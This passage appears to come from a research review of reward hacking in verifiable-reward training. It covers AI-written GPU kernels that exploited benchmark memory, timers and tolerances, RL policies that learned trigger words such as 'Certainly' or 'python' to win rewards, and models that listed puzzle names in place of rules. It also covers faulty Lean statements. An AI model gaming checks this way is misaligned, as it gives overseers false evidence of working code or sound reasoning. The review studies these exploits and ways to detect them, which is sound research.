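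In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x". Outside analysts could not confirm the results. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

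A flaw in KernelBench let new kernels get credit for the reference program's answer. The benchmark ran the reference first, and the new kernel could then receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a language model to write kernels by reinforcement learning, reports that a kernel could pass after calculating only part of the output. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that did nothing and still passed. More random inputs would not have exposed these kernels, because the memory held the right answer for every input. The *Kevin* researchers fixed the flaw by running the new kernel first.

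Later that year, Sakana AI's researchers published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks, then removed tasks whose outputs were all close to zero or hardly varied, and tasks whose reference program did unnecessary work. They also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests several input sizes and starting states.

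| Result | Speed-up over PyTorch |
|---|---|
| First announcement, February 2025 | up to 10–100× |
| New system, all 200 tasks | 3.13× on average |
| New system, without the flawed tasks | 1.49× on average |
| New system on robust-kbench | up to 2.5× |

The filter removed nearly 90 of the 200 tasks. If both averages are simple means, the removed tasks had an average speed-up of about 5. The figure of 1.49 also depends on the filter, since a language model judged which reference programs were inefficient.

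Lange and colleagues present two kernels as examples of cheating, but both appear to give the right answers. The first multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero except along its diagonal, by an ordinary one. The reference program carries out the full multiplication, zeros included, while the kernel only rescales each row of the ordinary matrix and runs 51 times faster. The second task includes a softmax, which converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Here each list has only one number, so its share is always 1 and the final output is the same for every input. The kernel writes that output directly and runs 124 times faster.

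Consistent with the second prediction, a more accurate correctness check would not remove these scores. The tasks themselves had to change, and *KernelBench v0.1* repaired many of them, for example by reordering steps that cancelled each other out.

Speed on one task may also not carry over to another. Some of the new kernels on robust-kbench became slower on input sizes the search had not used, though a more complex kernel kept its advantage.

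### Wrong answers within the tolerance

In other cases, the correctness check itself is wrong. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) quotes KernelBench's rule. If *y* is the correct value and *ŷ* the kernel's, the kernel passes when

$$|y-\hat y|\le\tau+\tau\,|\hat y| .$$

The tolerance *τ* is 0.01 for 16-bit numbers and 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. One task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average correct value is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. A kernel that returns only zeros passes easily at either tolerance. The paper reports exploits of this kind in a language model's attempts without any optimization for the score. Reinforcement learning would therefore have such exploits to reward from the start.

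A tolerance proportional to the correct value would reject the zeros, since their error is 100%. It would also reject sound kernels where the correct value is zero and rounding leaves a tiny remainder. Scaling the tolerance to the typical size of the outputs would reject the zeros in this task without rejecting those kernels.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists a subtler exploit. Suppose the task is to calculate the average squared difference between two lists of a million random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The result is almost always within 0.01 of 2, and the rule allows an error of 0.03 at *τ* = 0.01, so a kernel can return 2 without reading the lists. That kernel fails if the numbers are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, because the right answer is then about 0.67. *KernelBench v0.1* lets users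 draw inputs from several distributions, but uses the normal one by default.

This is the equivalent of domain randomization for kernels. It works here because the exploit depends on the input distribution, but it would not have stopped the memory exploit.

Random tests miss ordinary mistakes too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%. Its tests did not cover other input sizes, memory layouts or hardware. That figure measures how often the check was wrong, but it is a poor guide to the fastest kernels. A kernel that skips the work can be dozens of times faster than one that does it, so even a few exploits can take most of the top places in a ranking.

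A second check is more useful if it doesn't depend on the benchmark's own measurements. *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision. A kernel that seems to finish in less than about 0.14 milliseconds must be skipping work or doing work that the timer misses. This comparison catches only impossible speeds, so an exploit that produces a plausible speed would pass.

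### Kernel benchmarks in 2026

Exploits were still common in 2026. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels written by AI agents, or 14.5% of all submissions. The most frequent exploits were:

| Exploit | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with fewer digits than the task specified | 6.4% |
| Replacing the function that measures time | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a queue that the timer doesn't cover | 2.5% |
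| Saving the correct output and returning it during the timed runs | 1.6% |

Whether the first of these counts as cheating depends on the specification, because many applications can tolerate fewer digits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* calls it "partially defensible". SOL-ExecBench identified exploits by running checks while the kernels ran and by having a language model read their code, so the percentages include only what those methods could detect.

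Researchers who reuse older results have to filter them as well. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its kernels with Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers examined the fastest kernel the archive listed as correct. If it exploited the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest.

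Newer systems include such checks from the start. *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the processor. The verifier in *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model by reinforcement learning, distinguishes cheating from ordinary failures such as code that doesn't compile. The Stanford lab still calls designing a cheat-resistant reward an open problem and advises users to inspect high-scoring kernels themselves.

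*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each kernel in a setting close to the full software in which it would run, to counter kernels that move their work to a queue the timer doesn't track. The timer then records little more than the launch, and the work can still finish before the correctness check reads the output. In a complete AI system, later steps have to wait for the result, so the trick saves no time.

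## Training language models against verifiers with known errors

In the kernel benchmarks, researchers usually learned of a flaw only after an optimizer had exploited it. A direct test of predictions 1 and 4 starts with a verifier that makes no mistakes. Researchers add errors of a chosen kind, train a policy on the flawed verdicts, and track the policy's true accuracy with the original verifier. They have done this with random errors, whose effect a simple theory predicts, and with errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

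### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *α* and rejects a right one with probability *β*, whatever else the answer contains. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *β* and a wrong one earns *α*. The difference between them is

$$J=1-\alpha-\beta .$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. If *p* is the probability that the policy answers a problem wrongly, it changes during training as

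$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ*(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. When *J* is positive, *p* falls towards zero. When *J* is zero, training has no direction, and when it is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. As long as *J* stays positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

The slowdown grows as the policy improves. With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.1, the formula gives 70% of the training speed of a perfect verifier when half the answers are wrong, 56% when a tenth are wrong and 23% when a hundredth are. When few answers are wrong, a perfect verifier gives almost all of them the same reward, and GRPO magnifies the remaining differences by dividing by the small standard deviation. Randomly rejecting correct answers keeps the standard deviation large, so GRPO magnifies those differences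 less.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, which run it on sample inputs, and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Problems solved |
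|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at *J* = 0, as predicted. In the two rows with *J* = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to the last phase of learning, but their theory predicts that the verifier without false negatives should do better in that phase, and it did worse. The first phase fits the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, the formula predicts that learning is 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives, because rewards are rare and each one has a larger effect. With the eight answers per problem used in the experiment, it is only about 25% faster, because many groups contain no accepted answer.

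Trainers who know both error rates can correct for them by replacing each reward *r* with (*r* − *α*)/*J*, which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates from a small labelled set and applies a correction of this kind. The correction has to come after GRPO normalizes the rewards, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. It also magnifies chance variation, because it puts the two possible rewards 1/*J* apart, which is 10 when *J* = 0.1. It assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right, so it doesn't protect against a trigger.

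Gupta and Joshi collect results that limit the theory. Many trainers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. According to Rad and colleagues' equations, accuracy then settles at a level that depends on *J*, so longer training does not necessarily recover the lost accuracy. The effect of verifier errors also depends on the model. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the mathematics test MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although *J* was still 0.4.

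Even rewards that carry no information can appear to help. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but memorized test problems may explain part of the gain. When given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

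### Errors with a trigger

Egashira and colleagues used sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check them exactly. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. The flawed verifier rewarded these 256 outputs, and the exact verifier scored the same outputs without affecting training. On 500 separate problems, the trained models reached the following accuracy:

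| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
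| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The last three verifiers did much more damage.

When the verifier accepted near-misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then received the full reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled. The policy kept what it had learned, because getting close to the right answer requires much the same arithmetic as getting it exactly right.

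Egashira and colleagues then trained models against a verifier that accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer, such as those that were too high. This verifier made fewer errors at the start of training but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. A one-sided error can push a policy towards answers that are consistently too high or too low, while accepting near-misses on both sides does not favour either direction.

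A policy rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly" opened with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, while a policy rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code, which it could not run, and made up the output. For the sum above, the "python" policy gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637. With 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen policy trained on "Certainly" solved 90% of them, almost as many as the one trained with the exact verifier (91%), but the "python" policy solved 4%.

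These results strongly support the first prediction. Qwen lost 3.4 points when the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but 85 points when it accepted every answer containing one particular word. Egashira and colleagues note that complete collapse can start from a very low false positive rate, so an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the outcome. The pattern held across three random seeds for the main runs and in a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

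Whether a policy exploits a flaw also depends on the policy. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were exact. In another test, each verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The policies had trouble hitting most of these ranges, and the false positive rate usually stayed below 0.3.

### Conditional advantage

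To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues measured how each trigger relates to true success. They calculated the GRPO advantage $A^*$ of every output using the exact verifier, then averaged it over the set $S_t$ of outputs that contain trigger *t*:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

A positive conditional advantage means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same problem.

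Take two problems with four answers each. One answer to the first problem is right, so its true advantage is +1.73 and the others have −0.58. Two answers to the second problem are right, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. If a trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer to the first problem, and in one right answer to the second, its conditional advantage is

$$C=\frac{1.73-0.58+1}{3}=0.72 .$$

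A trigger that appears in two wrong answers to the first problem and one wrong answer to the second has

$$C=\frac{-0.58-0.58-1}{3}=-0.72 .$$

If a flawed verifier accepts every output with the second trigger, it accepts three answers in the first problem, one right and two wrong. Each gets an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces the right answer only a third as strongly as before and reinforces each wrong answer just as much.

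Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the original model's outputs. Four of them show the range of results:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
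| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering the question. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct answers. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear. Egashira and colleagues explain that true success does not reinforce these phrases. That explanation is incomplete, because the flawed verifier rewarded them whenever they appeared.

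Gupta and Joshi summarize the result as conditional advantage times initial frequency, but the four examples do not fit a simple product. The final rewards are 0.02, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.68 in order of increasing product, from "reason step by" to "to the result". Conditional advantage and initial frequency are more useful as separate warnings.

When "python" was rewarded only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting it, and training was almost as good as with the exact verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends only on the exact verifier, so it does not change with how often "python" is rewarded. A simpler explanation is that doing the arithmetic came to have a higher average reward. If "python" is always rewarded, it averages 1, more than doing the arithmetic can. If it is rewarded half the time, it averages about 0.5, which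 doing the arithmetic soon exceeds as accuracy rises from 20% towards 90%. When "python" was rewarded 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy at first fell and then began to recover after about 100 steps. Likewise, the nine-node checkerboard was harmless at *p* = 2 because a better design still scored higher.

### Right answers that the verifier rejects

The fourth prediction was that systematic false negatives would hold back learning without producing outputs that score well but fail. In the table, rejecting answers with the formula marker hardly changed final accuracy. The policies stopped using the marker and then learned normally.

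In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. The false negative rate began close to 1, so the policies earned almost no rewards at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both learned the arithmetic after a longer delay, so true accuracy recovered as predicted, but the rejections also changed the policies in a way that few trainers would want.

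A policy can adapt only if some right answers still pass. If a verifier rejects everything in one subject, training gives no information about it, and Egashira and colleagues expect a plateau at best. Real false negatives can also lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xu and colleagues in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right, often because the verifier did not recognize their format or notation. Correcting these verdicts during training raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

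The two kinds of error can interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rejection of English with the reward for "Certainly", giving the rejection priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

### Why the training record cannot expose accepted errors

Plotting the reward would not have warned anyone about "python", because the reward rises whether accepted answers are right or wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, separate the two effects. Let *P* be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier has no false negatives, true accuracy is *P*(1 − *q*), which falls when

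$$P\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dP}{dt}.$$

Suppose the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 70%. The reward has risen by 20 percentage points, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 30% to 24%.

The larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the more they influence the next update, which can increase that share further. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, true accuracy rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong.

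They also prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably tell wrong accepted answers from right ones. The verifier gives both the same reward, so training would have produced the same record if every accepted answer had been right. The stress limit on hinges has the same problem, since the second calculation repeated the solver's mistake.

Independent checks can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that the verifier also accepts. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each problem came with a hint that was right in those two digits but wrong before them. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but true accuracy was only 2.2%. The researchers then audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to train the policy against wrong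 ones. True accuracy reached 95.2%, close to the 97.2% they got by auditing everything.

Egashira and colleagues tried something simpler and replaced the flawed verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier once every ten steps turned the plateaus into delays. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use it every second step. In most cases the policies still learned to write the trigger, but they combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer and so gave no training signal, and the policies learned only from the exact one.

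### Leaky test suites

Ordinary verifiers have errors that nobody planted, and a policy may find no convenient trigger for them. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, so some wrong programs pass. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the verifier. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each verifier and registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

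The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the policies trained on them did only 0.20 points worse on separate exercises. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no increase in this share, although a four-point rise in one of them could easily have gone undetected.

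Some of these apparent false positives were not errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 from the first model and found that 47.6% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, disputed conventions or time limits. Even so, wrong code received a substantial part of the reward throughout training.

Training did not seem to teach the policies these mistakes, since untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted which exercises would later produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of these false positives came from 18 of the 250 exercises.

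"Certainly" earns a reward on every problem, while a wrong program that passes three weak tests on one exercise is usually useless on the next. Zhang's result applies to small models, short exercises and fairly short training, so it does not show that weak tests are safe in general.

### Wrong answers accepted on many problems

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how much it matters that a verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. Their policy was a tiny language model that multiplied two single-digit numbers. There were only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one, which kept the false positive rate constant. They varied only how many problems shared a wrong answer, from one to all 64.

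Suppose the verifier accepts 17 on a fraction *u* of the problems, and the policy answers 17 equally often on all of them. If the policy passes a fraction *V* of the time on every problem, the average difference between the reward for 17 and the usual reward is

$$u-V .$$

Because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem, rewarding the answer 17 on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. If the policy passes 60% of the time, an answer accepted on a quarter of the problems earns an average reward 0.35 below the policy's average and becomes rarer, while one accepted on every problem earns 0.40 above it and becomes more common. The full calculation gives more weight to problems where the policy often gives the answer and whose updates strongly affect one another.

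At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97%. When all problems had the same wrong answer, the average share rose to 16% and accuracy reached only 84%, though the ten runs varied widely and half ended below the starting share. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO, where the share fell by 10 percentage points when the wrong answers were separate and rose by 66 when they were the same. Giving every problem its own copy of the model removed the effect.

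This changes which errors are worth repairing. Li and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one common to all problems and one specific to each. Removing the common answer corrected as many errors as removing all the specific ones, but it led to accuracy that was 8 points higher at a low learning rate and 38 points higher at a higher one. About 6 of those 38 points appeared even without shared parameters.

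The researchers suggest that sharing may explain why Zhang found no growth while other studies found collapse. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured *u* in those studies, and Zhang's false positives stayed level instead of becoming rarer. The multiplication model is also tiny, and the researchers had trained it to produce the wrong answers.

Whether the same exploit works in many places matters less in structural optimization, where sensitivities lead the optimizer to a checkerboard pattern in each place separately. A language model finds exploits by chance, so success on one problem makes it more likely to exploit others only if the same trick works there.

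### Verifiers degraded one stage at a time

All these verifiers either accept or reject an answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied graded scores instead. The policy explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, based on ten features such as the user's role. Because the program has only 124,416 possible inputs, the researchers could calculate exactly which features determined each decision. The exact score is higher when an explanation names those features and lower when it names others.

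They then degraded one part of the scoring at a time and trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The true score started at 0.73, and where the table gives two final scores they come from two runs:

| Verifier | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
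| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Uses a program with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Confuses related features | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 15% | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Requires enough features, ignores extra ones | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The second and third verifiers often gave the wrong score but seldom changed which explanation ranked higher, so they did little harm. An error in a simulator's value for the stiffness of steel is harmless for a similar reason when every design uses steel. The verifier that ignored extra features led the policy to pad its explanations from five or six features to about eight. That verifier's score on new decisions reached 0.94 while the true score fell. Almost from the start, the verifier that checked only the decision gave every explanation the full reward, so the policy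 learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Randomly misreading features did more harm than the theory of random errors would suggest. With a 15% chance of misreading each feature, the verifier misreads at least one of the ten in about 80% of explanations. The effect on the score also depends on how many features an explanation names, so the theory does not apply directly.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that the type of failure depended on the selection error, whether the verifier was usually too generous or too strict, and how often its scores were all the same. For the same selection error, generous verifiers did more damage than strict ones. In ten further runs with different software and models, the verifier that ignored extra features always reduced the true score compared with exact training, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, whereas the original reduction was about 0.22. A test before training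 can therefore indicate the kind of failure to expect but cannot yet predict its size.

### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion in their survey. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. A policy can trigger false positives by using stock phrases that a language-model judge accepts, or by overwriting the test programs that check its work.

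The survey also explains why two findings seem to conflict. Plesner and colleagues concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Zhu and Kang found noisy data destructive. Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Scores fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A policy can't trigger such an error at will, but the wrong references match mistakes it already tends to make.

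The evidence comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare the direction of effects, not their size. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or with a few models.

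## Exact checkers of an incomplete requirement

Most of the verifiers in those experiments gave some outputs the wrong verdict. The second prediction is that correcting every verdict would still leave exploits if the verifier checks only part of what the trainers wanted. Two kinds of checker are close enough to exact to test this: a program that checks the output of a logical rule, and Lean, which checks mathematical proofs.

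### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, including details such as colour, and states whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a short logical rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it gives the right direction for every train.

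Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The verifier accepts the rule "a train goes east if it has a red car". It also accepts "train0 goes east", which only lists the one eastbound train. Helff and colleagues call accepted lists false positives because they don't solve the puzzle. But the labels are correct, so a more careful check of the labels would accept the lists too. This is a specification error, because the instructions require a pattern in the trains' attributes and the verifier checks only the labels.

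To detect lists, Helff and colleagues developed isomorphic perturbation testing:

1. Check the model's output on the original puzzle.
2. Give every train and car a new name, but leave colours and other attributes unchanged.
3. Check the same output on the renamed puzzle.
4. Count the output as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

The rule about red cars works whatever the names are, whereas "train0 goes east" fails once no train is called train0. The test uses only the final output, so it works on commercial models whose internal reasoning is hidden. It also catches lists disguised as rules. GPT-5 once wrote a rule that looked general but checked whether the train had one of several cars identified by name.

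Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. In the table, a puzzle counts as solved only if the output also passed under the new names:

| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles: solved | Hardest 250 puzzles: shortcuts | All 1,000 puzzles: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
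| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles, and nearly three quarters came from a single model, GPT-5 nano. More computation increased both real solutions and shortcuts. At high effort, GPT-5 mini failed to solve about 140 of the hardest puzzles and took a shortcut on 59 of them. At low effort, it failed on about 230 and took no shortcuts.

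Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and the Ministral family, and conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. A comparison within the OLMo family is more informative. OLMo-3.1 32B had more of the same training than OLMo-3 32B and took 13 shortcuts, though that is a small number.

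The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original verifier and the other from a verifier that used the renamed puzzles. With the original verifier, the model's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its reward kept rising while its score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points, where the maximum reward was 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment covers one run per verifier and one kind of puzzle, but only the verifier differed between the runs.

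### Renaming and re-analysis

Renaming the trains is like re-analysing a structure on a different mesh. Both tests keep the output fixed and change something that shouldn't matter, so a sound output should still pass.

However, unlike a finer mesh, new names don't give a more accurate answer to the same question. Re-analysis on a finer mesh would still pass the ever thinner columns under a deck, because they really are stiffer. The renaming test rejects lists even though their labels are right, because it adds a requirement that the output must not depend on names. In this respect it is more like a minimum column thickness than a better solver, so the result supports the second prediction.

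Mesh refinement and renaming also differ when they become part of the optimization. A finer mesh lets the optimizer use finer detail, but a policy can't list new names that it can't predict. If the replacement names came from a fixed set, the policy could learn to list them.

Renaming doesn't enforce the puzzle's full requirement either. A model could fully describe each eastbound train by its colours and other attributes and join the descriptions with "or". This list would pass because it contains no names, as long as no westbound train fits any of the descriptions. Testing the list on new trains would usually expose the problem.

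### What the Lean kernel guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI system writes a formal statement and a proof. Lean's front end translates the proof into fully explicit steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and any others the author has added.

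Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that the kernel guarantees nothing more. It never sees the original problem in English, so it can't tell whether the formal statement means the same thing. Their audit, which Gupta and Joshi cite, covered 13 published versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, mostly of these types:

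| Finding | Number | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Division where the divisor might be zero | 1,518 | Lean defines *a*/0 as 0 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 796 | 2 − 3 gives 0 |
| Roots, logarithms and similar functions outside their usual range | 540 | √−1 gives 0 |
| Division of whole numbers | 538 | 1/4 gives 0 |
| Added axioms | 199 | A proof can cite them without proving them |
| Counterexamples | 79 | The statement is false |

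Most of these findings are only warnings. For example, a division is harmless if other conditions keep the divisor from being zero. The total also counts many problems more than once, because seven of the 13 versions are of one benchmark, miniF2F. Only 398 findings came with a mechanical proof of an error, and half of those were the added axioms, all in the ProverBench benchmark.

Some faulty statements are impossible to prove. One problem defines *P* = *t*² − 12*t* + 180 for whole numbers *t* from 1 to 6 and asks for a proof that *P* = 160 exactly when *t* = 2. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction can't go below 0, so *t*² − 12*t* comes out as 0 and *P* is always 180. The statement is therefore false at *t* = 2, so every honest attempt to prove it fails.

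Others are too easy because they omit part of the problem. An olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality holds, but one Lean version contains only the inequality.

A statement can also have contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. One problem concerns an infinite repeating sequence of two letters whose shortest period is *N*. The Lean version included the assumption that no number below *N* is a period, but 0 counts as a period in Lean because shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a language model's proof that derives this contradiction without addressing the actual problem, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

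These faults raise some benchmark scores and lower others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores. In training with GRPO, an impossible statement would contribute nothing, but a weak or contradictory one would reward proofs of the wrong thing.

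A more capable prover can also reveal a fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing theorem

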